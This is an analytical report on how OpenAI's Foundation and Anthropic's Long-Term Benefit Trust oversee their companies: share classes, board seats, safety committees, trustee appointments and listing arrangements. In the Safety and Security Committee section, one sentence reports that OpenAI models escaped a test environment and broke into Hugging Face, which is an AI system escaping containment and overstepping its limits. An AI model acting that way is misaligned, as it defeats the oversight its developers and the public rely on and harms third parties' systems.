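The Foundation's control does not come from its 26% stake. It comes from a separate class of shares, OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board alone can appoint them, and it can replace them at any time. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, the company also needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
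- change the part of its charter that states the mission;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, mainly in acquisitions;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, according to OpenAI corporate filings cited by Not For Private Gain. Shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors they think care too much about the mission.

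The other shareholders would find it difficult to remove directors if the Foundation opposed it. Assuming each ordinary share carries one vote, they would need about 90% of their combined votes, based on the stakes at closing. They could not reach that without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors could not install their own directors.

The Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), written with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI, presents this as a risk for investors, because the body in control would no longer share their losses. It could be an advantage for the mission, since a Foundation without shares would have no financial reason to favour growth. But if it sold, the Foundation would also lose the votes that help it protect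 directors from removal.

The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares. Surrendering the shares is not listed separately, though it would presumably count as a change of control. The Foundation's own directors can therefore undo the arrangement fairly easily unless an attorney general takes them to court, while investors would find it hard to undo.

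### What directors may weigh on safety

Directors of an ordinary PBC balance the mission against shareholders' returns and other interests. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter instead requires directors to consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession that the attorneys general won.

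If directors are deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, for example, they may not consider the revenue a delay would cost. If they are deciding whether ChatGPT should carry more advertising, the usual balancing applies. Many decisions fall between the two. Cutting the testing budget and setting a launch date are both financial decisions that affect safety. The charter does not define "safety and security", according to Bracy, and OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets the phrase. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and mission can conflict just as sharply.

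Directors can also reach a commercially convenient decision without breaking the rule. They can reject a delay if they believe it would give the lead to a less careful rival, because that is an argument about the mission. Read literally, the rule bars them from considering the value of the Foundation's own stake, because the Foundation is a stockholder. But they could argue that more money for the Foundation would pay for more charitable work, which also serves the mission.

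### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's policy.

The committee's authority comes from a resolution of the non-profit's board dated 15 September 2024 and a contract in which the company grants the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Bonta's office is entitled to copies of the contract and any material amendments, and to advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Neither document is public, so outsiders know that the committee has a veto but not exactly which decisions need its approval.

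The largest uncertainty is whether the committee can stop training. It oversees the development of models, but the memorandum explicitly lets it stop only their release. A model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The approval right may well cover such tests, but that depends on its wording.

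The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all meetings of its board and committees, and he receives everything its directors receive. He therefore has better access than outside directors of a parent organisation usually do. He may still not learn of a problem if management fails to report it to the board, which was the old directors' complaint in 2023.

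Staff could help with that. The company must supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The committee's members are part-time directors, so without staff they depend on the company to tell them what to look at.

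### Who sits on the two boards

Nine people serve as directors of both the Foundation and the company. Altman is one of them, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo still has a seat. The other six are Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank; and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY. Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026.

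Kolter and Paul Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, and also became a member of the Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer of the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

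Christiano's appointment was probably meant to meet a deadline. The California memorandum gave OpenAI one year to have "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director" besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version calls for at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies that. California's wording is less clear, because "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the boards by one more person but would not have brought in a specialist.

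In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

The overlap weakens the Foundation's main power, which is to replace the company's directors when it disagrees with them, because the two boards can hardly disagree. If the company's directors neglected the mission, nine of the eleven people deciding whether to replace them would be those same directors, including Altman. Kolter and Christiano could object, but the other nine could outvote them on the full board by voting together. They have more influence on the committee, whose powers do not depend on replacing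 anyone.

OpenAI says it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since directors who attend the company's meetings know much more about it than a separate charity board would, and the 2023 board suffered from knowing too little. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required shared directors to take annual training on their duties to each board. The company's own compliance officer and outside counsel provide the training. It can remind directors which duty applies, but they still bring the same point of view to both boards. OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

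The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors, and the board itself decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the others easily pass a test of independence from management. Their financial independence is more doubtful. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain counts a majority of the directors as having business ties to OpenAI or interests in the sector. Customers want new products on time and may hesitate to antagonise an important supplier, though they do not necessarily want OpenAI to take risks, and a bank has good reason to want secure software.

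Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen goes further, calling the non-profit's control "illusory" and saying there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That is an overstatement, since the board did dismiss Altman in 2023, even if it could not keep him out, and Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested two delays. Weissman's doubt applies better to the Foundation's power to replace directors, which it is unlikely to use while the boards share most of their members.

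### A foundation that grows rich with the company

The Foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on the company it oversees. Its shares and warrant were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by assets, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months.

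Caution can therefore be expensive for the Foundation. If the committee halted a release and OpenAI Group lost 5% of its $500 billion closing value, the Foundation's share of the loss would be $6.5 billion, nearly 160 times what it gave away in 2025. No director would lose that money personally, but a director who hopes to fund cures or safety research would care that the Foundation had less to spend.

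Taylor presents the same link as an advantage, because the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on its mission. The Foundation has promised $25 billion, initially for health and for protection against the risks of AI, which it calls AI resilience. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how much of the mission the Foundation can achieve by spending money, since grants can pay for medical research but cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a model that the committee should have stopped.

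The main concern in Not For Private Gain is the warrant, because a tenfold target with a deadline rewards speed and might bias the committee's decisions on releases. The deadline is new, but the non-profit already had an interest in growth because the old caps paid it most if OpenAI succeeded enormously.

Testimony in *Musk v. Altman* by Taylor, the Foundation's chairman, gave critics another reason for concern. When a lawyer asked whether the non-profit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, and the Foundation does not need to run laboratories, but the settlement gave it the final decision on safety and Taylor described it mainly as a grantmaker.

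### Who can enforce the arrangement

In May 2026 Musk lost his lawsuit because he had brought his claims too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and an appeal would have to overcome the time limits before any court could consider that question. Musk was an unusual plaintiff because he was a co-founder with the money for a long trial. Most members of the public whom the Foundation exists to benefit cannot sue, though the attorneys general can.

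The attorneys general draw their powers partly from charity law and partly from the settlement. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice, with all material facts, before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute.

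The attorneys general cannot veto a proposal. One who objects has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and the memorandum sets no penalty for breaching it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle also act if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They would probably have to show that the directors had breached their duties, not just made a bad decision.

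In November 2025 Not For Private Gain quoted Bonta as saying that his office would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings as saying that hers was "not shy" about going to court. Bracy and Aguilar report that Bonta's office has since confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in reply to their public records request, but they do not say what it concerns.

The most detailed public check on compliance comes from Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring. In September 2026 it reviewed each condition and found no definite breach. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three conditions: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the resources owed to the Foundation, and the independent majority on the company's board. For many of the others it could only presume compliance, because the contracts, conflict-of-interest policies and meetings are private. The company must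 publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first had not yet appeared.

### The planned stock-market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided on the timing (Barmann, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*, 2026). By December, it expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In the meantime, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had originally sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had expected.

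The company needs investors' money. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Directors who need to raise billions every year have reason to consider what investors will think, even though they are not allowed to let this affect safety decisions.

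If OpenAI listed its shares, a two-thirds majority to remove directors might become harder to assemble, because scattered public shareholders often do not vote. But a listing would also let investors with only $2 million of shares sue over how the directors balance the company's duties. Everyone, including the Foundation, could also see from the daily share price what a delayed release had cost.

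EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its structure. Bracy writes that no charity of this kind has taken a company it controls public before, and that buyers may not realise the Foundation must put its mission above the share price. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive the listing. Apart from the Class B exception, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to give new shares a vote on directors. The Foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days to respond before agreeing to weaken its own Class N rights for the sake of the listing.

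## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have had the right to elect a majority of the company's board since November 2024. The trustees are outsiders with no stake in Anthropic, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company it oversees. The trustees' appointees first formed a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026 but lost it the next month after a resignation.

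### A shareholder with almost no money at stake

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for the company's Series A funding round in 2021. They reworked it with outside lawyers, and when the Series C round closed in 2023, the company amended its charter to create the Class T shares. When it announced the trust that year, Anthropic said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because directors would still answer only to stockholders, so it had created "a different kind of stockholder".

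The trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows. Most trusts exist for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees mismanage the money. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, and its trustees work towards a stated aim. This trust's aim matches the one in Anthropic's charter, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The first charter, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Trustees have the same balancing duty as the company's directors, which is looser than OpenAI Group's mission-only rule for safety decisions.

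Trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. They serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

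The number of directors the trust could choose grew in stages, from one of five to two and then three. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The last stage was due on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money quickly, and the trust gained the right to a second director in July 2024 and a third that November. The board now has seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the trust fills four, holders of common stock fill two and investors with voting preferred stock fill one.

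Class T shares also entitle the trust to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. For a transfer of shares carrying half the votes or more, the notice is only five days. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. However, loops reads the charter as giving the trust notice, after which it must act through the directors it elected. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, citing the company's prospectus, that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself either. It would have to find directors willing to do so.

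Anthropic expected the trust to focus on rare decisions with very large consequences rather than on ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust would make sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

### How stockholders could override the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust, it did not publish the percentages of stockholder votes needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI developers on the site AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and quoted the percentages in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could meet the requirement in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust's final stage began.

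| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1: founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Route 1: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Route 1: all other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Route 2: all voting shares except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Investors in private companies usually buy preferred stock. Some of Anthropic's preferred shares carry no vote and do not count on either route. The first route needs all three groups to agree. In a hypothetical split, the founders have 30% of the votes, the Series A investors 10% and later investors 60%. Before November 2025, holders of just over half of all votes could have changed the trust if they held a majority of the votes in each group. Afterwards, they would have needed at least 72.5% of all votes.

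The first route always requires the founders' support. The second might not, but since November 2025 any group with more than 15% of the votes has been able to block it. Outside investors who thought the trust too cautious would therefore probably have needed the founders' support. The trust was more vulnerable in a dispute with the founders. If its directors had tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the founders and investors might well have united against it.

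An amendment to the charter's provisions on the trust also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. When the trust had elected one of the five directors, the other four could give that approval. Once it had elected two, those two could block an amendment, because the other three were only 60% of the board. On a board of seven, an amendment needs six votes.

This protection works only if the trust fills its seats. For about a year from May 2024, the board seems to have had four members, one of them chosen by the trust. The other three made up exactly 75% of the board, so they could have approved an amendment if the rule counts directors in office rather than seats. The trustees may have made their own powers easier to remove by being slow to appoint a second director. Filling every seat would still not guarantee the protection, because the trust's appointees are free to vote against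 the trust.

The trustees' rules are in a separate trust agreement. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped to draft it, report that the same amendment procedures cover the agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the board vote protected the trust agreement as well as the charter. loops found no clause in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 that would let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of other classes, so loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman had read the older charter in a similar way but suspected that he had misunderstood it. The charter also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which could in principle commit the trust to choosing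 directors in a particular way. The listing brought new amendment rules and a founders' share with 50.1% of general votes.

### Trustees and directors, 2023 to 2026

The dates below cover both the trust and the board seats it fills.

- 2023: Anthropic named the first trustees. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US.
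- December 2023: Matheny left.
- April 2024: Christiano left.
- May 2024: The trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy left the board.
- May 2025: The trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.
- June 2025: Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, became a trustee.
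- 21 January 2026: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee, and Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms.
- February 2026: Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and deputy White House chief of staff, joined the board.
- 14 April 2026: The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its appointees now held four of seven seats.
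- May 2026: Kreps resigned from the board.
- July 2026: Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee.
- August 2026: Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.
- October 2026: Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies. The trust has apparently not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023, and Shah is the only remaining original trustee.

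Board appointments were late as well. The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023 but did not do so until May 2024. It appointed the second about ten months after gaining the right to do so. Its appointees became a majority of the board 17 months after the certificate allowed it, although Anthropic had promised this only by 2027. Stein-Perlman asked publicly about the first delay, and Anthropic does not seem to have explained it. Difficulty recruiting may be part of the reason, since prominent executives often have conflicts of interest. Loops presumes that such a conflict led to Kreps's resignation.

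Liddell's appointment makes it harder to establish when trust-appointed directors became a majority. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen him when it announced that he had joined the board. When Narasimhan joined two months later, Anthropic stated that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. That would require four of the seven directors to be trust appointees, including Liddell, because three of the seats were held by the Amodei siblings and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

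That majority lasted only a few weeks. After Kreps resigned, the trust's appointees were three of the six directors, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tied vote if he is a director without a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei would therefore have had the deciding vote if the trust's appointees had all voted against the other directors, although the trust could have changed this by filling the empty seat.

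### Whether the trust is powerless

The best-known criticism of the trust came before the voting thresholds were public. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) noted that stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust by a supermajority of undisclosed size. He suggested that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. They might never need to vote, because trustees who expected to lose their powers would avoid displeasing them. He also argued that Anthropic could easily publish the percentages, and he took its silence as a sign that the terms were weak. He accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and he did not ask for it to have as much power as possible.

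Anthropic defends the override by calling the trust an experiment and arguing that people rarely get something like this right on the first attempt. If nobody could amend the trust, a design mistake or a bad group of trustees might do lasting harm, perhaps at the worst time. A rising threshold allows corrections early on, when the trust is untested and the company's models are less dangerous, and gives the trust more protection later. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders' interests, and investors might not have accepted the trust without it.

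Readers of Stein-Perlman's post objected to the word "powerless". One argued that it would be accurate only if investors could easily stop the trust from overriding their interests, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Another suggested that, after the events at OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic might have been hiding strong terms rather than weak ones, because strong terms would worry investors who wanted predictable management. Stein-Perlman doubted this, since the company sometimes boasted of the trust's independence.

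The charter settled part of the dispute, since its thresholds rule out a simple majority of all votes and the first route gives each group a veto. In a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, Stein-Perlman tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". But he could not tell how many investors would have to agree, because he could not work out who held which voting shares. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or let an outsider he trusted read it.

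Anthropic has answered mainly by describing the trust in general terms. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told Stein-Perlman in response to the first post that he expected the company to publish more about its governance. More than two years later, on 22 October 2026, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The public therefore has to rely largely on Anthropic's word that the trust is independent, although the secrecy does not prove that the terms are weak.

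The trust has put four people on the board, so "powerless" is too strong. It is better compared, as one reader also suggested, to OpenAI's old board, whose decision to remove Sam Altman did not last. Anthropic's employees and suppliers of computing power could put similar pressure on the trust's directors, whatever the stockholders' thresholds were. The trust has apparently never forced a decision on an unwilling company, so its power to do so is untested. A paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors holds a power of termination.

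### Who holds the trustees to account

The trustees answer mainly to one another. They serve one-year terms, so they must regularly decide whether to keep each other, and Morley and colleagues present this as a form of accountability. It should help with a trustee who misses meetings or behaves badly. It does much less if the whole group has become too trusting of management, because it is then likely to choose new members who share its outlook.

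The company's executives also influence the choice of new trustees. Trustees don't have to follow their advice, but a candidate whom the chief executive strongly opposes would presumably have difficulty being appointed. Consulting executives can keep out people who could not work with the company, as well as people who would challenge it for good reasons.

Someone must be able to take trustees to court if they ignore the trust's purpose. The trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Stein-Perlman first feared that the company and these stockholders could use it to subvert the trust. He later reported that an independent person had told him the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. A reader suggested that the holding period might be meant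 to deter investors who buy shares to force a quick change.

Stockholders could sue trustees who neglected their returns, since those returns are among the interests the trustees must balance. The larger difficulty is that the agreement gives members of the public no comparable right if they think the trustees are too lenient with the company. Anthropic's trust is not set up as a charitable trust, and its known rules give nobody a public role like that of the attorneys general at OpenAI.

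Trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from Anthropic. The company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or where the expense or effort would clearly be disproportionate to the benefit. These exceptions look narrow as written, but trustees need to know what to ask for, and the public cannot see what they have requested or received.

Cuéllar's move shows a gap in the rules on financial independence. He was a trustee for about seven months and then took a senior job at the company he had helped oversee. When he joined the trust he was planning to return to Stanford, and there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his judgement. Still, a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and a ban on holding shares does not remove that incentive. A waiting period before trustees could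 accept such a job would reduce the concern, though it might make trustees harder to recruit.

### Expertise for a safety mandate

Anthropic described the first trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, the specialist in AI safety, left in April 2024, and no trustee appointed since then has made a career in that field. The four members in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics.

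The trustees' main job is to select directors, which may depend more on judgement of character and experience of large institutions than on technical knowledge. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to act under pressure and on incomplete information. Stubbs helped to discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Trustees can also ask Anthropic for resources, which might include outside experts.

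But the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks, where the lack of a specialist matters more. If executives report that a model has passed its safety tests, somebody has to recognise when the tests were poor. Trustees without specialist knowledge can ask sensible questions but may struggle to judge the answers, especially if the only experts they consult work for Anthropic.

Trustees with security expertise may also favour speed. When Fontaine joined, Dario Amodei said in Anthropic's announcement that democratic nations had to keep their lead in responsible AI development for the sake of global security. A trustee who agrees may see a long delay as dangerous in itself. That is a legitimate view of the mission, but it makes the trust less likely to oppose Anthropic when the company wants to move fast.

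The trust has chosen mostly business leaders as directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, experience that is relevant to judging whether the evidence for a product's safety is good enough. Liddell has run the finances of several large companies. Neither has worked in AI safety research. At OpenAI, a computer scientist chairs the equivalent committee, and Christiano is one of its members.

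In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems fair given the appointments so far. Experienced outsiders can make a board more disciplined, but it may still depend on Anthropic's own researchers to judge when a model is too dangerous to release.

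## Anthropic as a listed company: the trust, the founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The new shareholders have almost no say in how the company is run. The Long-Term Benefit Trust still chooses most of the board, but the listing gave seven co-founders a lasting majority of general shareholder votes and, reportedly, a veto over one of the trust's four seats.

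Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors. Together, the shares sold carry only about 6.5% of the general votes, a rough estimate based on the founders' disclosed percentages.

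### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to share in profits from the right to vote. The table draws on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which both summarize the company's prospectus, the disclosure document for share buyers.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
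|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | Full | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
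| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes the trust's directors |

General votes cover almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Stein-Perlman once suggested that the two companies might be able to abolish the trust, but they now have few votes because they hold mainly Class N shares in Anthropic. These shares convert to Class A if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so the buyer would get the votes.

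### The Founder LLC

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a company owned by Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each of them has one vote on how to use the share, regardless of how much Anthropic stock they own. Any four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

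After the offering, each of the seven founders held about 3.2% of the Class A shares, a stake that carries 1.6% of the general votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. Together, these stakes add about 11 percentage points to the Class F share's 50.1%, so the founders control roughly 61% of the votes when they agree. Selling more Class A shares to the public would reduce the 11 points but not the 50.1%.

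Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With seven founders, this would happen only if some abstained or they split three ways. If one founder left, the other six could tie three to three. Class A holders would then decide the outcome, and the founders own only about 22% of that class.

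A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can lose membership of the LLC, and the others can remove a member for cause. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that successors also count towards the minimum, which could keep the share in force for much longer.

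When it does lapse, the board becomes staggered, with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Ordinary shareholders would then hold a majority of the general votes for the first time, but if the three seats they elect came up in different years, they would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. The trust would still choose a majority of the board.

### The seventh seat and the board's committees

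When Anthropic listed, the investors who held preferred stock lost their separate seat on the board. Class A and Class F holders now elect three directors together, so the founders in effect choose all three. Two of the three are Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board.

Most accounts of the prospectus give the trust the other four seats without qualification. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten CTV News story, reports that the trust elects only three directors outright. It nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier". These accounts are compatible if the seventh director formally counts as one of the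 trust's. In that case, the trust lost some power in the listing, because it had previously filled all four seats without anyone's consent.

Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows Anthropic's founders to control its nominating committee, which gives them a check on the trust. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. Anthropic expects to use the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat. A majority of the board is independent, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees.

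Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's equivalent can halt a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it is less clear who would decide at Anthropic whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

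The board could still make the decision itself under its general authority over the business. If the two committee members wanted to stop a release and management refused, they would need two more votes on a full board. The trustees could not give the order themselves because, according to the prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

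### Counting the votes

Suppose the trustees want to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders want to keep him. Only the board can dismiss him, which takes four votes when all seven directors are present. The trust can replace its own three directors until all three agree with it. The three directors elected by the founders would vote against dismissal, so the seventh director would decide.

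| Seventh director | For dismissal | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust | 4 | 3 | Amodei goes |
| Sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Amodei stays |
| Abstains | 3 | 3 | Amodei stays |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Amodei stays |

Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest and might sit out the vote. With the seventh seat empty, the trust's directors would then win three votes to two. But if the other two directors stayed away as well, the remaining three would fall short of the usual quorum of four.

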